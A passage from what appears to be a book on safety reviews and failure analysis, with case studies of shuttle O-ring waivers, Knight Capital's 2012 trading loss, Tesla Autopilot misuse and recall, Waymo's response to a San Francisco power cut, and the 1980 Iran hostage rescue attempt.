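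NASA's specifications did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but foam had hit it on many flights, and managers had come to see the damage as something to repair between missions. Three months before Columbia's final launch, a large piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster, but the next readiness review still approved the following flight. NASA had fixed the booster joint after Challenger but continued to accept other anomalies. Vaughan describes a similar decision-making process behind the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

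To resist that habit, reviewers need to set a limit before the flight and decide what they will do if the flight exceeds it. The calculated maximum of 0.090 inches could have been that limit. But when a ring lost 0.171 inches, the project took only a week to find an explanation, change the leak test and present the problem to headquarters as closed. A stricter rule would have grounded the shuttle until a test had reproduced the damage.

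The limit also has to be clear. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, argued on the night before the launch that the booster was qualified only for 40 to 90°F. Mulloy replied that this range applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald pointed out that such a large mass of fuel would cool by only a few degrees even in extreme cold, so a limit on its temperature did not protect the rings.

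Each waiver also needs a new argument that starts from the original requirement. In February 1985 the headquarters review accepted the damage from flight 51-C by referring to a review held 11 months earlier. At the time of that earlier review, nobody had seen soot get past a primary ring in flight, so the old argument did not cover the new damage. The 1985 review also relied on "redundancy", more than two years after Marshall had concluded that the secondary ring might not seal. Anyone rewriting the argument from the beginning would probably have noticed both problems.

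Feynman found a good example inside NASA in the testing of the shuttle's flight software. An independent group tested each new version as if it were a sceptical customer, and it took any error seriously and investigated how it had arisen. Feynman saw no sign of slipping standards there, but managers had begun to suggest cutting the expensive tests because the software had worked for so long.

Strict rules can cause long delays. A ban on flying with any O-ring erosion would have grounded the shuttle after its second flight, and Thiokol expected some of its long-term fixes to take several years. The 53°F limit Lund proposed in 1986 would have caused much less delay. None of the 24 earlier launches, several of them in winter, had been colder than that, so Mulloy's fear of waiting until April was probably exaggerated. Even a limit of 65°F would have delayed only four of those flights. On the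 evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol had first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon.

Writing a new argument takes engineers time, and if every small deviation requires one, people will start copying the previous argument. Russell's request to close the O-ring problem followed pressure from Marshall to clear items that had been open for more than six months. NASA could have kept the full procedure for failure modes that would kill the crew and used a shorter one to accept less serious problems.

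## Knight Capital: a software change installed on seven of eight servers

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had written new software to replace some old code, but a technician installed it on only seven of eight servers. Like the shuttle's flight software, the old code had a long record without trouble, but only because nobody had used it for nine years. On 1 August 2012 it started running on the eighth server, and it bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for. Within 45 minutes it had built up positions that cost Knight more than $460 million.

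The main account is *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement with Knight. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

### One flag with two meanings

The servers ran Knight's order router, a program that took customers' orders and sent them to the stock exchanges. The router could split a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. For example, to buy 1,000 shares for a customer, it might send ten child orders for 100 shares each.

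On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was due to launch its Retail Liquidity Program, intended to give individual investors slightly better prices. Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. The new code was meant to replace an unused function called Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that determined how the router treated an order. Once Knight had deleted Power Peg, setting the flag to "yes" would start only the new code.

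Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, where an order with the flag could still start it. Power Peg originally had a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards. If Power Peg had then received an order to buy 1,000 shares, it would have kept buying after reaching 1,000.

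### Three trading days without a warning

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, on a few servers each day. A technician missed the eighth server, and no second person checked the work. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, but the router group did not.

Installing software in stages can expose a fault while it affects only a few machines, provided those machines do the work that triggers it. NYSE's *Technical Changes in Support of Retail Order Program* (2012), a notice to trading firms, set the programme's start for 1 August. Until then, Knight's customers had no reason to send orders that would carry the flag. Trading on the three days before the launch could show whether the new code interfered with ordinary orders, but not how any server would handle a flagged one.

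The staged installation also meant that old and new code would run side by side for several days, even if the technician made no mistakes. During that time, the same flag would start the new code on some servers and Power Peg on others. A reviewer with the installation plan could have asked what a server still running the old code would do with a flagged order. A new flag would have been safer, because it would not have started Power Peg on the servers running the old code.

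The SEC does not describe any review of the new code, so it is unclear whether or how Knight reviewed it. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reports that, according to NYSE officials, Knight had successfully tested the exchange's new system earlier in the year. On launch day the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. A reviewer could therefore have read every line of the new code and correctly found no fault without preventing the loss. Approval of a software change covers only the code the reviewer is shown, so someone else has to confirm that the same code is installed on every machine.

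Knight may have had little time to prepare, because the SEC approved the exchange's programme only in early July, although Gandel reports that the NYSE had published the details the previous October. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, told Gandel that exchanges usually start a new system with a few test stocks, but that this one opened to all stocks at once. The NYSE replied that it had told firms to begin with only a few.

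### 97 e-mails, then 212 orders

At about 8:01 on launch morning, the router began handling flagged orders for pre-market trading. In response, an internal system sent 97 automatic e-mails to a group of Knight staff before the market opened at 9:30. The e-mails mentioned the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Anyone who knew about the installation and read one would have had a strong clue that Power Peg was still on a server.

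When the market opened, flagged orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information did not reach the router. The 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion in 74 others, including many shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight was therefore often trading at prices that its own orders had moved against it.

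While the orders were still going out, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This put the old code back, including Power Peg. Customers were still sending flagged orders, which now triggered Power Peg on these servers as well as on the eighth.

Returning to the last version that worked is a standard response to a faulty release. In the Kitchen Soap blog post *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), the software engineer John Allspaw asks whether anyone should be surprised that Knight's engineers did this. The trouble had started on the day the new code went into use, so it was the obvious suspect. But the old version had been safe only because nobody sent it flagged orders, and removing the new code did not stop those orders from arriving. The engineers would have had to block the flagged orders first, or disconnect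 the router from the market.

Knight could not undo most of the trades either. The TRADE reports that the NYSE reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, later said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses". Knight Capital Group (2012) reported trading losses of $457.6 million, or $461.1 million with related costs. The company had to raise $400 million from investors within a week and merged with another trading firm the following year.

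### What Knight's reviewers had examined

Knight had reviewed its safeguards several times in the year before the loss. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls to block erroneous orders and any orders that would take the firm past a preset financial limit. Knight's compliance staff assessed the firm's controls with business and technology staff in 2011 and concluded that the controls satisfied the rule.

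According to the SEC, the assessors mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had controls on orders before they reached the router but no adequate check on the orders it sent out, a gap that a list of existing controls could not reveal.

Later reviews had the same weakness. They did not cover how code was installed or whether unused code remained on servers, and staff disagreed about whether some of the procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that the controls existed. Before evaluating anything, staff had to spend considerable time correcting an inaccurate description of Knight's systems. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but he believed he was certifying that the controls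 themselves complied.

Knight also had a smaller accident to learn from. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate prices when the market opened on Monday, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a check of the test data to a checklist, but it did not ask whether it could stop erroneous orders from any of its systems, whatever the cause.

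When the SEC (2013) announced the penalty, its enforcement official Daniel Hawke said that brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned, which is the basic question of an FMEA. A reviewer who applied the standard prompt "fails to stop" to the router would have listed unlimited buying and selling as the effect and found almost nothing to list as existing protection, even without knowing that Power Peg existed.

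### Finding the fault and limiting the damage

The SEC names several inexpensive checks that Knight lacked. Some would have helped staff find this fault, and others would have limited the damage from many faults.

| Check | Purpose | What it could have done at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Retest Power Peg after moving the counter in 2005 | Find the fault | Shown that Power Peg no longer stopped |
| Have a second technician check the installation | Find the fault | Shown that one server still had the old code |
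| Include the automatic e-mails in routine monitoring | Find the fault | Given staff up to 89 minutes to act before the market opened |
| Compare orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Limit the damage, if a mismatch stops the router | Caught the excess orders soon after they began |
| Halt trading automatically at a preset financial limit | Limit the damage | Capped the position, whatever had caused it |
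| Tell staff when to disconnect a faulty system | Limit the damage | Shortened the 45 minutes |

A second technician's review is the check closest to the mistake, but if both technicians work from a list of seven servers, both will miss the eighth. A better check starts from the servers that are receiving orders and confirms which version of the code each one is running. Allspaw asks what made the technician confident that the installation was complete, such as a dashboard or an alert. The SEC does not say, so it is hard to know whether a second person would have noticed the mistake.

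An automatic halt does not depend on anyone noticing the missed server, and Knight already had part of what it needed for one. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit on its total position, counting long and short holdings together, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The final position of $6.65 billion was more than 3,000 times the limit. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the position. At that rate of loss, a halt at $2 million would have cost about $140,000, and a halt at $100 million about $7 million. These figures are rough because some orders would already have been on their way to the exchanges.

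Knight relied instead on people watching a screen. Senior staff saw the account filling up as soon as the market opened, but the monitoring program did not show the limits, gave no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Meanwhile, Knight was losing an average of about $10 million a minute. One trading group elsewhere in the firm had a system that automatically shut down some of its strategies when they exceeded their loss limits.

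Schapiro (2012), in *Introductory Remarks at SEC's Market Technology Roundtable*, called Knight's failure a "technology 101" issue and said that limiting the harm from an error is not as good as preventing it. That is true of any one error, but a firm can't prevent a fault it hasn't found. The test data in 2011 and the missed server in 2012 had little in common except that both led to trades Knight did not want. A halt triggered by the size of the position or the loss could have limited the damage in both cases, just as the Therac-20's circuits stopped the beam without detecting the faulty code.

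A limit low enough to stop every runaway program quickly will also stop legitimate trading on some busy days. Allspaw (2019) compares Knight with the NYSE, which halted its own trading for about three hours in July 2015 after finding a fault. Critics had blamed Knight for not stopping, but a *New York Times* opinion piece treated the NYSE's halt as unnecessary. Staff who have to decide during an incident can expect criticism either way, which is a good reason to agree on the limit beforehand.

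In his 2013 post, Allspaw objects more broadly to treating the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident. The SEC was comparing Knight's conduct with a rule, and its lawyers already knew the outcome. The e-mails, for example, look like an obvious warning now, but the SEC does not say how many similar messages staff received on a normal day, or whether earlier ones had been false alarms. Allspaw also questions the rule's requirement that controls be "reasonably designed", because regulators may judge a design reasonable until it fails.

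This objection is weaker for the automatic halt. A reader commenting at Kitchen Soap pointed out that, well before the accident, the SEC had required controls on orders as they entered the market, including financial limits. Even without foreseeing Power Peg, Knight's reviewers could have noticed that the firm's limits could not stop an order.

Regulators now expect both kinds of check. UK rules require trading firms to test their algorithms and to have a kill switch that immediately withdraws unexecuted orders, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, found that the ten firms it examined introduced algorithms slowly. Good practice included sending small pilot trades into the live market and examining the results closely. Sending a pilot order through each of Knight's eight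 servers and watching the result would probably have exposed the missed server within seconds. Many of the ten firms blocked orders that breached a control from leaving their own systems. Some of the ten still had no formal written procedure for putting an algorithm into use.

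## Tesla Autopilot: use outside the intended conditions

Tesla intended Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, for certain roads and for drivers who kept watching. Many people used it elsewhere or stopped watching, despite warnings in the manual. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, linked such misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes and called it foreseeable. Tesla blames the drivers and is appealing against a $243 million verdict over a 2019 crash.

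### What Autopilot needed from the driver

Autopilot combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which held a set speed and slowed the car to keep its distance from the one in front, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. This is Level 2 on the automated driving scale used by the engineering body SAE, at which the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary.

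The manual for the 2019 Model S limited Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver", as quoted in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Traffic joins and leaves a limited-access road by ramps, so the car should not meet stop signs or crossing traffic there. The manual told drivers to hold the wheel, and the car repeated the instruction whenever they turned Autosteer on.

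Autopilot depended on a suitable road and an attentive driver, but the software did little to ensure either. Tesla let drivers use it on ordinary two-lane roads, where it capped the speed at 45 mph unless they overrode the cap with the accelerator. To check that drivers were paying attention, the car sensed whether their hands were on the wheel.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, raised both problems after a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016. It recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether the driver was engaged. According to the District Court, Tesla did not respond. Tesla contends that NHTSA later rejected the recommendations.

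### 956 crashes

NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after several Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles that were attending earlier accidents. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 crashes of this kind, including some with road maintenance trucks. All 16 happened on controlled-access highways, the type of road Autopilot was for. Where there was video, the scene ahead had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes for which NHTSA had detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, which passed Tesla's test of attention, but they were not paying attention. None took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, and four had received no alert since they last turned Autopilot on.

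NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, covers 956 reported crashes up to August 2023. The investigators set aside 489 of them, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not fully in use. These also include 75 crashes involving a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious system. The other 467 crashes fell into the following groups.

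| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer without meaning to, and the car left the road | 111 | 0 |

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) includes 109 frontal crashes in which investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, it was visible for at least five seconds before impact. A car at 70 mph travels about 510 feet in that time, which is more than an alert driver needs to stop on a dry road. Among 135 drivers whose reactions the investigators could trace, 82% braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

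In the Autosteer crashes, the car did what its designers intended. A driver who turned the wheel hard enough switched off Autosteer but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the driver's override. Rival systems that NHTSA tested paused their lane-keeping while the driver steered and then resumed it. Reviewers using an FMEA with separate rows for Autosteer and cruise control could have found nothing wrong with either, because the danger came from the combination and from what the driver believed about it.

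NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could use freely. It also thought the name Autopilot encouraged people to trust the car too much, whereas rivals used words such as "assist". NHTSA concluded that the gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

These counts do not show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, because nobody had a reliable crash rate. Tesla mostly received data on crashes that triggered airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police set off airbags. Autopilot may have prevented more crashes than it contributed to, but its designers could still have made it harder to misuse.

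### The recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2.03 million cars with Autopilot, stating that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed recall query opened* reports that the remedy, a software update, added checks when drivers used Autosteer off controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls, and suspended drivers who were repeatedly inattentive. Almost 99% of the cars had received the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Tesla still did not block Autopilot on roads outside the manual's limits.

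On the day NHTSA closed the first investigation, it opened another into whether the update worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Nobody can tell whether the crash rate had fallen without knowing how far the updated cars had driven. But a safeguard that drivers can decline is likely to miss some of the drivers who most need it.

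### A dropped phone in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on, a few miles from his home in Florida. The two-lane road had no central barrier and ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. He had pressed the accelerator to go at 62 mph instead of 45, and the car had displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through the junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

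The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian but gave no warning of them. McGee accepted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance the car would cover in about 11 seconds at that speed.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $42.6 million and the punitive damages at $200 million.

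Tesla argues that McGee caused the crash and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (quoted by Carscoops). The company told NPR (2025) that he was speeding and "overriding the car's system" while he looked for his phone, and that he had taken responsibility. McGee testified that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs. The victims' experts conceded that he might have crashed without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in ordinary cars.

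NHTSA had taken a different view of misuse in 2022, writing that using a vehicle in an unintended way "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the behaviour is foreseeable. McGee's record is a good example of foreseeable misuse. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, and he often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing to use Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use. He also said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla had once released a video stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", which undermined the manual's warnings, though there is no evidence that McGee saw it.

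At trial, the victims named three missing safeguards: geofencing, which blocks a feature outside approved roads; a camera to monitor the driver; and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, objects that none was standard in 2019 and that juries judge old designs with hindsight. It also points out that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake when there is no hazard, and the car behind may hit it.

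The objection is fair for the braking but weaker for geofencing and driver monitoring, because the NTSB had made recommendations on both before Tesla built McGee's car, and Cadillac had sold a system with both since 2017. It is less certain that either safeguard would have prevented this crash. Geofencing would have kept Autopilot off that road, but McGee could still have reached for his phone at 62 mph.

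A reviewer has to judge whether another design would prevent more harm at a reasonable cost, which is easier than dividing the blame for one crash, as a court must. Among two million drivers, some will look away from the road however clear the manual is, and the designer can plan for that without excusing them.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla took the case to a federal appeals court. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to overturn the verdict. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla withdrew Autopilot from its US range in January, a month after a California judge ruled that the name was misleading.

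NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving, which, like Autopilot, needs a driver's supervision. It upgraded the investigation in 2026 and, according to heise's *Tesla's remote control function*, extended it to about 3.2 million cars. The agency is examining whether the software can detect when its cameras cannot see well and how it alerts the driver (NHTSA, 2026). In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported another death with driver assistance switched on, though that alone does not establish the cause. The NTSB found that the driver in a fatal crash into a house in Texas had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

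### Writing down where a design should work

An operating domain (in full, an operational design domain) is a written list of the conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work, such as road types, speeds, weather and light. A reviewer can take each limit and ask what happens when the car crosses it. For road types, Tesla argued in court that at Level 2 the driver decides when to use the system. SAE divides responsibility the same way, but the limit then protects people only if drivers know it and obey it. The list can also be incomplete, as New York's building code was when it left out the corner winds on Citicorp Center.

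Standards for other products have long required designers to think about misuse. ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". ISO 14971, for medical devices, has almost the same definition, which would cover an operator's hurried corrections on a machine like the Therac-25. The EU's AI Act adds misuse resulting from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems, although cars mostly fall under separate legislation.

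ISO 12100 also ranks the remedies. Designers should first remove the hazard, then guard against what remains, and use warnings only for what is left after that. Tesla relied heavily on warnings for a hazard it could have reduced by design.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in a road vehicle is broken, but the vehicle meets a situation that its specification overlooked or its sensors cannot handle. This includes situations that foreseeable misuse helps to create. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electronics. Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They redesign the car to deal with the known hazards, and use simulation and road tests to look for unknown ones. The full standard dates from 2022, and only a preliminary version existed when McGee bought his car.

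### "The driver is watching"

Reviewers need no special tools to apply this. They can write an assumption as a plain sentence, ask what would make it false, and find a response to each answer.

| What makes it false | What happened with Autopilot | Design response |
|---|---|---|
| The driver looks away with a hand on the wheel | All 11 drivers in the emergency-scene crashes with detailed data had their hands on the wheel | Track the driver's eyes with a camera |
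| The driver expects the car to stop by itself | McGee thought it would stop for a parked car | Choose a modest name; demonstrate the limits before first use |
| The driver thinks Autosteer is still on | 111 cars left the road | Sound a distinct alarm; resume steering after a small correction |
| The driver ignores the alerts | McGee had 23 strikeouts | Make the suspension outlast a restart |
| The driver falls asleep or becomes ill | A risk in any car | Slow down and stop with the hazard lights on |

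The responses also need review. A car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash, and an eye-tracking camera is unlikely to detect that a driver looking straight at the road is thinking about something else.

The middle column comes from crashes, so a reviewer would not have had it before Autopilot's launch. The reviewer could have predicted most of the first column without crash data, because people were already using phones and falling asleep in ordinary cars. Confusion about whether Autosteer was on would have been harder to predict from a specification, but Tesla could have looked for it by watching ordinary drivers correct the steering in a simulator or on a test track.

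### Where foreseeability runs out

A product can be misused in too many ways for a reviewer to list them all. "Readily predictable" is an imprecise test, but a misuse is easier to predict if people already do something similar, if it takes less effort than correct use, or if the product encourages it. Looking at a phone while using Autopilot meets all three conditions, since the car seems to drive well without help. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, acknowledged that drivers can become complacent because a highly automated system seems so reliable.

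In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. If the same share held for the recalled cars, about 140,000 of them would have had a driver who believed this.

Taping a weight to the steering wheel to fool the sensor takes effort and some ingenuity, so a reviewer might reasonably miss it before anyone has done it. That is no longer reasonable after the first reports, so reviewers have to keep adding to the list of foreseeable misuses while the product is in use. ISO 21448 limits that list by excluding deliberate alterations to the system.

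A designer can also avoid much of the guessing by detecting the dangerous state directly, as the Therac-20's circuits did. A camera that detects when the driver's eyes have left the road will work whether the distraction is a phone, a sandwich or a crying child. However, some drivers will dislike being filmed or find the alerts annoying. The Chamber of Commerce argues that if courts demand too many safeguards, manufacturers will stop offering helpful features.

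### 7,000 dark traffic lights

Some conditions can make a design fail even when nobody misuses it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

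Waymo had designed for dark traffic lights, and its procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. The trouble came from the number of dark lights. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 cars each send a request every two hours, or about 8 requests a minute, and that staff can answer 20 a minute. If a power cut makes each car send a request every 20 minutes, 50 arrive each minute and 30 go unanswered. After ten minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait 15 minutes. A reviewer could have done this calculation before the power cut, but only by treating the fleet as one system, because an analysis of a single car at a single dark junction would have shown a cautious design working well.

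Stanford CIS points to another effect that is harder to calculate. Some stopped taxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A simulation with hundreds of cars, real street widths and a limited number of staff could have revealed this.

Waymo has not published how many requests its cars made or how long they waited, so outsiders cannot check how close to the limit it runs on a normal day. Its main remedy is to send the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of Waymo's precautionary checks, so someone needs to test how safely the cars cross without them. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage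 Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could put out the traffic lights, block the streets and cut the phone network that carries the cars' requests, all at once.

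## Military and policy plans: Iran, Cuba and Oakland

After the power cut in San Francisco, Waymo could take its taxis off the road, study the backlog and change its software. Planners of a military rescue rarely get a second attempt, and their opponents will try to stop them. In April 1980 the United States tried to rescue the Americans whom Iranian militants had held hostage in Tehran since November. The mission ended at a desert refuelling stop because too few helicopters still worked, although no one had yet attacked the rescuers. Eight men died in a collision as the force prepared to leave.

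The main account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980). The Joint Chiefs, the heads of the US armed services, had approved the rescue plan. After the mission, they commissioned a review by six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway, none of whom had been involved in the operation.

### Eight helicopters, six needed

Eight helicopters were to fly nearly 600 nautical miles from an aircraft carrier to a site called Desert One, at night and at low altitude. Transport planes would meet them there with fuel and the rescue force. The helicopters would then carry the rescue force to a hideout, where it would wait to raid the embassy the following night. The planners decided that the mission would need at least six working helicopters to continue from Desert One.

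About two hours into the flight, one crew landed and abandoned its helicopter after a cockpit warning indicated that a rotor blade might be about to fail. An hour later the others flew into a cloud of suspended dust, and then into a denser one, where a second helicopter lost several flight instruments and its pilot turned back. A third reached Desert One with a hydraulic failure that nobody could repair before daylight, which left five usable helicopters.

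The mission could therefore lose two helicopters but not three. If each fails independently with probability 0.1, the chance of losing no more than two is:

0.9⁸ + 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷ + 28 × 0.1² × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.96

The chance of losing three or more is then about 4%. It rises to about 20% if the probability of each failure is 0.2, so a planner who underestimates the failure rate by half underestimates the risk to the mission by a factor of five.

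Dust invalidates this calculation because it affects every helicopter at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that each helicopter has a 5% chance of failing on a clear night and a 55% chance on a dusty one, and that one night in ten is dusty. The average failure rate is still 10%, but failures now tend to happen on the same nights.

| Helicopters launched | Chance of fewer than six left: independent failures, 10% each | Independent failures, 20% each | 10% on average, with dust |
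|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.8% | 20% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 3.3% | 7.4% |

Two more helicopters would almost eliminate the risk if each helicopter had an independent 10% chance of failing. They would barely reduce the risk from dust, which can affect all the helicopters at once, so the planners would do better to find a way through the dust or wait for a clear night.

Holloway's group concluded that an unconstrained planner would probably have wanted 10 to 12 helicopters. The task force had chosen eight after studying 18 months of records for that type of helicopter, and it wanted a small force to avoid detection. One more working helicopter that night would have made six. But the helicopters reached Desert One 50 to 85 minutes late, and the planners had allowed about an hour to spare before daylight. Holloway's group thought that continuing so late might have ended worse than abandoning the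 mission.

Two of the three losses also depended on what the crews knew. The blade warning meant that a blade had lost gas pressure, perhaps because of a crack or a leaky valve. In more than 38,000 flying hours, nobody had found a crack in this type of helicopter's blades, and the manufacturer had calculated that a cracked blade would last about 27 hours at 120 knots. The same warning had interrupted a training flight, but nobody had researched it for the crews. The pilot who turned back was about 25 minutes from the edge of the dust. He later said he would probably have continued if he had known that the weather beyond it was clear. The crew of the leading transport plane knew it was clear, but the force was keeping radio silence.

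### Secrecy and the missing reviewers

In December 1979 the task force's weather team had access to figures on how often suspended dust occurred in Iran, and a table by place and month eventually went into an annex to the plan. But to protect secrecy, the team passed information to the pilots through an intelligence officer, and the helicopter pilots said nobody had warned them about the dust. They expected to navigate by sight, using night-vision goggles, and nobody had set a minimum visibility for continuing the mission.

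A reviewer who read that annex alongside the flight plan could have asked what the helicopters would do in dust. For example, transport planes, which had better navigation equipment, could have led them as pathfinders. Holloway's group thought pathfinders would most likely have brought the second helicopter to Desert One and allowed the mission to proceed.

Early on, the task force considered forming a small group of experienced outsiders to criticise the plan as it developed, but decided against it to preserve secrecy, so the planners reviewed their own work. The Joint Chiefs received three briefings, without the staff who normally help them examine a plan and without a "murder board", a panel that looks for flaws in a plan. As far as Holloway's group could tell, nobody had issued a final written plan that the chiefs could study between briefings.

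The task force also rehearsed the parts of the operation separately. It tested the Desert One refuelling with two transport planes and four helicopters, fewer than would be there on the night. At the real site, engine noise drowned out voices, the commander had no recognisable command post, and some helicopter pilots did not know who was giving them orders. A full rehearsal would probably have exposed this confusion, but it would have exposed the dust problem only if the aircraft had happened to encounter dust.

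Secrecy held until the aircraft had left Iran, and losing it could have led to the hostages' deaths. But adding a few reviewers would have only slightly increased the number of people who knew something about the operation. For future missions, Holloway's group recommended a standing panel of perhaps five to seven experienced officers, some of whom would review each plan without helping to write it.

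*Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff* was much harsher. Odom had attended one of the briefings and wondered how the chiefs "could know what they pretended to know about feasibilities". He called the lack of pathfinders "wholly inexcusable", because transport planes had guided the helicopters in a 1970 raid on Son Tay, a prison camp in North Vietnam. Leroy Manor, a member of Holloway's group, had commanded that raid. If the task force had asked someone like him to review its plan, the question of pathfinders would probably have come up. Odom also blamed himself for encouraging confidence in the mission after seeing too little of the rehearsals.

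Holloway's group acknowledged that it was judging with hindsight but still considered the plan feasible and the decision to go ahead justified. It had evidence to assess the flight to Desert One, but not the raid itself. The group wrote that once the Iranians began to react, the study of probabilities became "essentially a matter of conjecture".

### A "fair chance" in Cuba

Nineteen years earlier, the Joint Chiefs had reviewed a plan whose success depended on how Cubans would react. The CIA was training Cuban exiles to invade the island and overthrow Fidel Castro. The chiefs' *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* of 3 February 1961, published in Foreign Relations of the United States, evaluates the military part of the plan. At that stage, the plan was to land at Trinidad, a town on the south coast near mountains where anti-Castro guerrillas were active.

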